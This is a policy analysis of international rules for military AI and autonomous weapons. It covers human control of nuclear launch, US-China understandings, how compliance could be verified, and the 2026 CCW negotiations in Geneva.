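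### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without definitions or inspections, and it required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine launch its missiles. It also covered only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be acting consistently with it.

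Trump and Xi apparently reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

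The word "major" could make the understanding useless against accidental escalation. Nobody would call a few warning shots between uncrewed boats a major military action, but they could well start an accidental war.

Promises of human control over nuclear launch may also be harder to keep in a crisis. In the wargames behind *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, vulnerability to cyberattacks encouraged players to delegate launch decisions in advance or automate them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, countries are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI if they are confident that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government is therefore probably more likely to keep its promise if it does not fear losing its missiles in the first hour of a war.

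A person kept in charge may still trust a machine's warnings too much or too little. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) reports a tabletop exercise on nuclear command in which players trusted human sources more than machines. That makes them less likely to obey a false alarm blindly, but it could also lead them to dismiss a machine's correct warning that an alarm is false. In April 2025 the institute held a scenario exercise covering the following five years for more than 60 officials, technical experts and others (*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*).

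### Why rivals might agree, and what could go wrong

Rivals that refuse a ban because they want to keep their weapons can still accept most of these measures, which don't require giving them up. They also want to decide for themselves when a war starts, so they have a reason to prevent accidental ones. CNAS notes that Chinese military doctrine emphasizes "effective control" during a crisis, which an accidental war would destroy. Bilateral agreements are also usually more specific than the voluntary declarations on military AI that many states have joined.

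A government can begin alone. CNAS recommends that the United States first declare that it will follow such rules, then seek small changes to its existing agreements with China, and later negotiate new agreements. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. This makes the proposal easy to adopt, but suggests the rules would change American behaviour only slightly.

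Supporters of a ban may object that traffic rules for autonomous weapons make the weapons seem normal. They have some reason to be suspicious. CNAS considers large-scale deployment at sea and in the air probably inevitable and thinks confidence-building measures may be more productive than trying to ban the weapons. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, also calls a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic and turns to risk reduction. A government could use an agreement on boats as an excuse to reject a treaty in Geneva. But states can pursue both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons and missile defences one day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

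The objection that the measures fail when states need them most is harder to answer. India and China had several agreements to limit forces along their disputed border, yet their soldiers fought deadly clashes there from 2020. CNAS thinks the agreements may still have saved lives, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. Some Indian observers believe both countries have regularly violated the agreements since then. A broken promise can also make a crisis worse if the other side treats it as a reason to retaliate.

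The measures are more useful before a crisis, when they can prevent some of the incidents that might start one. If two fleets meet 500 times a year and one meeting in 1,000 leads to shooting, they can expect a clash about every two years. Rules that halve the risk per meeting would reduce that to about one every four years. During a crisis, either side could suspend all the rules that CNAS proposes except its ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines.

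## Can compliance with the rules be verified?

A navy can see whether a rival's uncrewed boats keep their distance, but it can't see whether a rival's drone waits for a person's permission before attacking, because the difference may lie only in the software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes it as virtually impossible to prove that a drone's software contains no autonomous mode. The two physicists wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that supports a ban, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

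A state that promised to have a person approve every drone strike could change the software after inspectors left. It could also obey the rule for years while keeping an autonomous version on a server to use if a war began. Verification, which means checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, would have to detect both kinds of cheating.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

States often have good reason to refuse more thorough inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about a state's forces that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

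In their model, a state that cheats completes its new weapon with probability λ in each period. If it does not succeed, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The model assumes that everyone learns of the weapon once it works, so the chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, that is 37 percent. The state stays honest if this chance times its loss from the agreement's collapse is greater than its expected gain from the weapon. The model is probably too optimistic for autonomous weapons, because a rival may not learn that a hidden software mode works until a battle, and perhaps not even then.

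Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without entering a shipyard.

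The trade-off between verification and security looks severe for autonomous weapons. Satellites and spies can count drones but can seldom tell what their software does, so a state would have to let inspectors examine the code. An inspector who knew which shapes and heat signatures trigger an attack would know how to build decoys, and those decoys might fool every drone of that type.

### Technologies that are easy or hard to control

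In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 military technologies to find out why states have managed to control only some of them. They focus on two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, which depends on its physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, since inspectors learn more secrets when they examine a widely used one.

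| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with few or no inspections, as with warships and tanks |
| Military version hard to recognise | Agreements that need intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones since 2006 |

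Limits on a weapon can become easier to verify over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for its space programme. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from large, well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

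Vaynman and Volpe think military drones were still easy to tell from civilian ones before 2006, but cheap commercial models have since blurred the difference. They expect the same problems to prevent international controls on military AI. A rule on autonomy may be even harder to verify than their scheme suggests, because verification would require telling autonomous military drones from other military drones. Both kinds can come from the same factory and sit in the same hangar, and converting one into the other may take minutes.

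The forecast rests on only five cases in the dead zone, which the two researchers classified themselves. They count the absence of agreements on motor vehicles as strong support, but states may never have wanted to limit such vehicles. Politics also matters, since uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). But the technology makes some rules much harder to check than others, whoever is in power.

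### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Verification doesn't have to catch cheating at once, but the longer detection takes, the more a state gains by cheating. A simple game shows how much the delay matters. In each period, two states each choose whether to keep an agreement or to arm. Each receives R if both keep the agreement and P if both arm. A state that arms secretly while the other keeps the agreement receives T, where T > R > P. Both value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where 0 < δ < 1. The other state discovers the cheating after k periods and then arms for good.

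A state that always keeps the agreement receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat receives T for k periods and P in every period after that, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, so that R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P). Rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Take R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. If T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, restraint holds with a delay of up to six periods. If cheating is more tempting, with T = 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75, and restraint holds with a delay of at most two periods.

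The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The example assumes that the two states are alike, that detection is certain after a fixed delay, that there are no false alarms, and that neither state knows of a last period after which it could cheat safely. Coe and Vaynman's model uses a chance of detection in each period instead of a fixed delay, but the two approaches agree when discovery is immediate. In that case, k is zero and the left-hand side is 1, which is always enough because R is larger than P. Coe and Vaynman likewise find that perfect monitoring would support an agreement no matter how tempting the weapon is, provided the monitoring itself gave neither side a military advantage.

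War makes the condition harder to meet, because a government that fears defeat next month cares less about next year. With δ = 0.7 and T = 5, restraint holds only if the delay is no longer than one period. With T = 9, it fails even with a one-period delay.

Discovery also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors need four periods to find a breach and their government hesitates for another three, the cheat can profit for seven periods, which is one too many in the first example.

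### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed to leave the software alone and check afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. Their method uses a "hash", a short code that a computer calculates from a digital file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The procedure has five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, his hands on the controls, the commands he gave, and codes that identify him and his commander.
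2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections, while the state keeps the full records.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack and recalculates the hash. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

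The method largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since an enemy can learn nothing from the hashes and the state hands over the footage only once the footage has lost its military value. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. The organisation could choose which attacks to check at random or in response to suspicions, for instance that a drone reacted faster than any person could, or that a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

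However, a hash cannot prove that the original record was honest. An army could film an officer at a console while software gave the commands, or have him approve every target without looking. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating. A simpler way to cheat would be to use drones without a glass box, because investigators would first have to learn of an attack and establish who carried it out.

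Random checks are also more likely to catch repeated violations than a single one. If inspectors examine 1 percent of attacks, they have a 1 percent chance of examining any particular illegal attack. If an army carries out 100 illegal attacks, the inspectors have about a 63 percent chance of examining at least one.

The delay between an attack and its audit also matters. Altmann suggests it could be months, though probably not much more than a year. If each period in the game lasted two months, a year's delay would be six periods, which is just short enough when T = 5 and far too long when T = 9.

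Loitering munitions and other drones that destroy themselves make verification harder because the data on board is lost at impact. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before then, but jamming may prevent this. If an operator chose a tank and the drone then lost its link and hit a bus under terminal guidance, the record would contain the lawful order but not the mistake.

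The scheme also works only with a rule that requires a person to order each attack, and most governments in Geneva are not proposing one. It could be adapted to a looser rule if the sealed record contained the target profile, search area and time limit that the user set before launch. The experts' mid-2026 draft would require weapons to be "traceable", so states might have to keep some of this information anyway, but the draft leaves investigations to each state. Altmann suggests that governments could begin the scheme voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

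### Wreckage, factories and visible features

Investigators can also work backwards from a suspicious strike. This worked unusually well in Zaporizhzhia because the drone's computer was not encrypted. A case in Libya is more typical. According to Lawfare, a United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it. Physical damage at the strike site cannot settle such a dispute, and the state that launched the drone has the best evidence.

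Inspecting factories and test ranges could reveal a violation before anyone used the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which a state would find hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they conclude that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is fairly convincing for a fleet of autonomous submarines but much less so for a small drone, because a few engineers can train its software on an ordinary computer and test it in a field.

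Lamberth and Scharre describe two ways to stop an owner from changing the software after inspectors leave. A monitoring device could report every change, but a harmless update on the eve of a conflict might look like preparation for an attack. Alternatively, the manufacturer could build the permitted functions into chips that nobody can reprogram. This would prevent useful repairs as well as cheating, and an owner could still replace the chip.

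In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed stricter oversight of any military system that needs machine learning to function and helps to choose targets or apply force, whether or not a person supervises it. This would make it less important to know which mode a drone is in, because a munition that can switch between human approval and autonomous attack would always be covered. The chair's definition in Geneva has a similar advantage because it depends on what a system is capable of. But somebody still has to establish what the software can do, and a state could deny that an autonomous mode exists.

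Physical features are easier to check. Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts under the wings. He concluded that it was too late for one, since around 40 countries already had armed drones. Such a ban would also have been hard to verify for quadcopters, because a soldier can tape a grenade to a camera drone in a few minutes.

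Limits on the number of large drones or uncrewed warships are more realistic. Several Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads, because other states could count missiles more easily than they could check what was inside. But such a rule also restricts weapons that nobody objects to. States can reduce the danger of spying by limiting where inspectors go and for how long. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to end inspections after a set period. But inspections can continue only while governments allow them. Russia stopped admitting American nuclear inspectors in 2023, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

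### Chemical and biological weapons

States have banned chemical and biological weapons, which both come from technologies with many civilian uses, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention by inspecting facilities and overseeing the destruction of stockpiles. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

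Vaynman and Volpe attribute the chemical inspections to the narrow role of chemical weapons in armed forces. Inspectors who visit a nerve gas store learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Chemical companies worried more about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on the inspections. But a narrow military role does not explain why biological weapons are different, because Vaynman and Volpe give modern biological weapons the same scores as chemical ones (hard to recognise, few military uses, many civilian uses) yet place them in the dead zone.

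Compliance is probably easier to verify for chemical weapons than for biological ones partly because of the quantities involved. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and therefore factories and stores that inspectors can find. It can grow a biological agent from a tiny sample, so destroying its stockpile does little to prove that it has given up the weapon.

Autonomous weapons resemble both. Inspectors could count drones and watch workers crush them, as they do with chemical shells. But the targeting software is more like the biological sample, because a single hidden copy is enough to restore the capability. Armed forces also use drones for many more purposes than they used gas, so inspections would expose more secrets. A ban on possessing autonomous software would probably end up like the biological convention, with a clear prohibition but no reliable way to show that everyone obeys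 it.

Even a ban on using autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the ban on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators have attributed several gas attacks to Syria's armed forces, partly by analysing chemical samples and the remains of munitions. Sarin leaves traces in soil and in victims' blood, but an autonomous strike can leave the same crater and wounds as a piloted one.

### Rules that need little checking

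The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40 percent of the weapons they regulate. Its researchers consider this a warning to optimists about AI governance. But states may still follow rules that have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures.

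A rule needs less verification if a breach is obvious to the state it harms. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology, though the victim can then respond only after the damage. How obvious a breach is depends greatly on the rule's wording. If two navies agree to keep autonomous boats five kilometres from each other's ships, a captain who sees a boat at three kilometres still has to find out whether a person or software is steering it. He would need only radar to detect a breach if the rule covered all uncrewed boats.

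Other rules depend on the threat of retaliation. In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) discusses a pledge by the nuclear powers not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. He quotes the nuclear policy researcher James Acton, who says that the pledge would not be "verifiable in the traditional sense" but would be "enforceable", because each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate. Acton may be too confident about detection, since cyberattacks can stay hidden for months. Klare also wants to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking missile submarines. Such an attack would be hard to miss, but if it destroyed most of a country's submarines, the victim might have little left to retaliate with. Being able to detect violations is therefore not enough to enforce a rule if a single violation can decide a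 war.

States have their own reasons to follow some rules whatever their rivals do. An army wants drones that won't attack its own vehicles and that disarm themselves when they get lost, so it has good reason to test for both. It has much less reason to test whether a drone can recognise surrendering soldiers or enemy civilians, and the people at risk cannot inspect the tests.

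## Should the rules be legally binding, and where should they be made?

Even without a treaty, an army has reason to test whether its drones attack its own vehicles. But rules that mainly protect other countries' soldiers and civilians need outside pressure, and most governments want a treaty to provide that pressure. The United States and Russia oppose a treaty, so its supporters must either weaken it until both countries can accept it or go ahead without them.

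### Strict rules or broad membership

Whether a rule is legally binding doesn't determine how strict it is, since a treaty can demand almost nothing and a declaration that no court will enforce can promise a great deal. Legal force mainly makes a promise harder to drop. Parliaments usually have to approve a treaty, many countries then write its prohibitions into their criminal law, and leaving takes time (a year in the case of the CCW), whereas a new president can abandon a declaration at once. In wartime, though, fear of retaliation seems to have restrained armies more than the legal form of the rules did.

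A strict rule with few members can prevent more unlawful strikes than a weak rule that covers every army. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak rule covers every army's drones and prevents 10 percent of unlawful strikes. A strict rule prevents 90 percent, but only among its members, whose drones would otherwise carry out 20 percent of those strikes. The strict rule then prevents 18 percent of the total, and it does better than the weak one as long as its members would otherwise account for more than about 11 percent of the strikes. However, the states most willing to join are probably those that would have carried out the fewest unlawful strikes anyway.

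The calculation is different for accidental escalation, because a rule about encounters between two navies has no effect unless both follow it. If every dangerous pair of rivals includes at least one state outside the treaty, the strict rule prevents no clashes.

| Risk | Weak rule that includes the major powers | Strict rule without them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attacks | Some benefit, if armies compare their tests and reviews | Large benefit in members' forces, none elsewhere |
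| Unlawful attacks | Little, since it mostly repeats existing law | Members give up the most dangerous weapons, but states at war are likely to stay out |
| Nobody answerable | Little, while each state investigates itself | Members could accept outside investigators |
| Machines deciding to kill | None | Meets the objection in members' forces and makes the weapons harder to defend elsewhere |
| Lower cost of going to war | None | Almost none, because the states best able to fight distant wars stay out |
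| Mass killing by swarms | Little | Fewer stocks and factories, but the largest remain |
| Repression | Little or none | Little, since a ruler who plans it will not join or will not comply |
| Spread to armed groups | Considerable, if every main supplier checks its exports | Limited, because buyers can turn to suppliers outside |
| Accidents between states | Considerable, if rivals agree on procedures | Almost none where one rival is outside |

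Singapore told a United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. Austria had taken the opposite view a year earlier, warning that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus. Reaching Critical Will, which supports a treaty, adds that governments chose strictness over consensus for mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

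### The Geneva talks before 2026

CCW states held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, as Digital Watch records, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which mostly restated that existing law applies and that people remain responsible. It then produced little of substance for several years. In November 2023 the parties gave it the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair later called this "a carefully crafted formula" at consultations in New York, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let supporters of a treaty work on its contents while opponents could say they had not agreed to one.

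The consensus rule also gives a single state power over procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual CCW meeting unless the parties restricted observers, so the whole meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and approved the dates for 2026.

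Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number passed 70 during the expert group's March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the treaty's 128.

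### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report gives a working description of autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. States also agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment", that they should reduce bias in the systems, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

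The description is broader than earlier versions in one respect. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, while the final version requires only that they are "operating together". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station would not have been part of the weapon. Under the new wording, parts of a loose network might count as part of the weapon merely because they can help find or select a target. States could then have to conduct weapons reviews of sensors and analysis software that are not usually thought of as weapons. The chair said the two wordings mean the same thing, but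 Sari doubts it and expects such questions to return in negotiations.

Several safeguards in the earlier drafts did not survive. In the debate the following week, these were the ones that delegations most often named:

- Reliability, predictability and traceability. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of all three.
- The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Brazil considered this an obligation under existing law, and the ICRC said it had enjoyed broad support.
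- New legal reviews after a modification, which France and Ireland mentioned.
- Limits on changes to a weapon's mission parameters. France wanted more work on changes that the system makes itself, and Norway on human authorisation of major changes.
- Ethical considerations, which Cuba, Ireland and Panama wanted to keep.

Delegations disagreed about whether the report still followed the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba listed the approach among the things the report had failed to reflect.

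Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Diplomats identified them to Reuters as the United States and Russia. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on the last day that the two countries' opposition had put an agreement in doubt. The American delegation gave a milder account, saying that the group had run out of time on questions such as when to review modified systems. That evening the chair suspended the formal session and asked the parties to finish the text in another room, so outsiders can't match each deletion to a delegation.

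In March the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected. In the compromise wording, "human" describes only the judgement, and "control" has no modifier.

Türkiye has reservations about legal reviews and human control. It also told the group that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Because Türkiye exports so many armed drones, its absence from a treaty would matter more than that of most countries its size.

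### Where governments stand

The positions below come from statements that delegations made at the preparatory meeting in September, in an automatic United Nations transcript.

| State | What its delegation wanted next |
|---|---|
| United States | More work on how existing law applies, a mandate of several years, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice |
| Russia | A group that remains a forum for discussion; no new restrictions; each state to choose its own form of control |
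| China | Continued development of rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | More time for deliberation, no stigma on the technology and no parallel talks elsewhere |
| Israel | Further discussion, with the form of any rules left open |
| France | A mandate that could be for negotiations, or another that wins consensus |
| Germany | Further work on "a meaningful instrument" |
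| United Kingdom | A mandate that builds on the report and keeps broad support |
| Italy | Progress towards "effective multilateral governance" |
| Spain | The best possible mandate within the CCW |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A mandate to negotiate, which most of them wanted to end in a binding protocol |

These six states and Belgium later sponsored the proposal for quick treaty talks. In March, Belgium complained about a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, and in October it warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW. Ukraine did not speak in the September debate. It had earlier sided with Russia and the United States in wanting to keep the word "lethal".

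The larger European states were more cautious than their smaller neighbours. None of the five in the table insisted on a binding treaty, and only France clearly mentioned a negotiating mandate as its own option. Press reports tend to blur these positions. The AFP report *ONU avança em processo de regulamentação destinada a "robôs assassinos"* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) contrasts a majority that favours a binding agreement with countries that have the technology and oppose one, notably the United States and Russia. France and Britain also have advanced arms industries, but neither spoke against a binding agreement in September. Still, a government that will accept any mandate that wins consensus puts little pressure on those who block a strong one.

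China's position is harder to determine. Its statement was a few sentences long and did not mention legal force. Its demand for a mandate acceptable to all is consistent with wanting rules, but also with expecting other states to block them.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted in favour, five voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained. The new wording was a step forward, because a year earlier the General Assembly had asked only for the completion of the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

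The vote overstates support for a treaty, however. An "instrument" need not be binding, and voting for a resolution in New York does not commit a government to any particular text in Geneva. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is still a large number, but it suggests that dozens of the 163 had not committed to binding rules.

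### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. The seven sponsors wanted to move faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda the same day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the most detailed account of what followed, reports that a clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028, but the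 text became weaker in each round.

| Time | State of the text |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as one to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
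| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors. Other sources support his main point. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and eventually accepted "elaborate". The Guardian also blamed Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

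The American role in those last hours is less clear. According to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the United States opposed a mandate for binding rules. But in Løvold's account, it was Russia that held out against the 2:00 text. The United States may have been ready to accept that text, or it may have been glad to let Russia take the blame.

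### What the mandate leaves open until 2028

Under the adopted mandate, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could make decisions by vote rather than by consensus.

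The experts' mandate has advanced. According to a United Nations (2022) document, their task from 2021 was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the focus moved from measures to the elements of an instrument, and it is now the instrument itself. The group can no longer fulfil its mandate with another list of ideas, though it could do so with a set of voluntary guidelines.

The largest open question is whether the result will bind anyone. The group may recommend that the result become a protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that this path is "not closed". Any state can still block a protocol at two points, by refusing to join a consensus in the group or by objecting when the CCW parties meet to adopt the result.

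Whether the instrument will prohibit anything is also undecided. The reference to prohibitions disappeared, but Thöni expects the talks to work out which weapons the law of war would allow states to ban and which they can only regulate. Delegations have not settled whether to write new rules or only clarify existing ones. They can also reopen the September elements, since the group recommended them without prejudice to later discussions, and could use that chance to restore the lost safeguards or to remove more.

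A strict, binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely unless Russia and the United States both change their positions. American policy could change after the presidential election of November 2028, but the new president will not take office until January 2029, when the group's two years will be over. A modest text with some binding provisions seems more plausible. The extra sessions and expert subgroups that the United States has requested would be a reasonable way to draft one, but they could also delay the work past the deadline.

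### Staying in the CCW

The best argument for the CCW is that the main military powers all take part in it. India, Russia, South Korea and South Africa want to keep the subject there. South Africa supports negotiations but told the September meeting that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. The ambassadors at the talks also bring lawyers and officers who know how the weapons work.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a state can belong to the convention while rejecting most of its protocols. The United States and Russia could therefore let other states adopt a strict protocol and stay out of it. Their preference for using the veto instead suggests that they expect a protocol to affect them anyway, perhaps because allies would refuse to operate alongside banned weapons or because courts might come to treat the rules as binding on everyone.

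Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. Negotiations could then start even if some parties refused, but the conference would probably still have to adopt the text by consensus. Panama also questioned whether a group that cannot negotiate is worth its cost, and proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if its old mandate is repeated.

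The CCW's recent record is poor. Its latest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. Procedural disagreements prevented the November conference from even reviewing how states are carrying out the existing protocols.

### The General Assembly and a separate treaty

The General Assembly can negotiate a treaty, adopt it by vote and open it for signature, even though its resolutions do not bind states. The closest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the final draft in March 2013, and a few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Governments could do something similar in 2028 with a text from Geneva, if it is strong enough to be worth adopting.

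Adopting a treaty by vote doesn't ensure that the states with the weapons will join it. In 2017, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at a conference set up by the General Assembly, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. For autonomous weapons, the Assembly still has advantages over the CCW. Countries outside the CCW can take part, and delegates can discuss policing and human rights, which is difficult in the CCW because it focuses on armed conflict. Those topics matter because governments could use the weapons against their own people.

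A group of willing states can also negotiate a treaty on their own, as Canada and its partners did for mines. Cluster munitions are an especially close parallel. In November 2006, a CCW review conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate about them. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo the following February, and 107 states adopted a convention in May 2008. Løvold believes that states serious about protecting people from autonomous weapons now have to look outside the CCW.

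This route is faster and allows stricter rules, since the organisers can limit invitations to states that accept the aim. But both of those treaties banned weapons that many armies could do without. A treaty on autonomous weapons without China, Israel, Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States would leave out much of the world's experience with military drones. It could still guide countries that have not yet bought these weapons.

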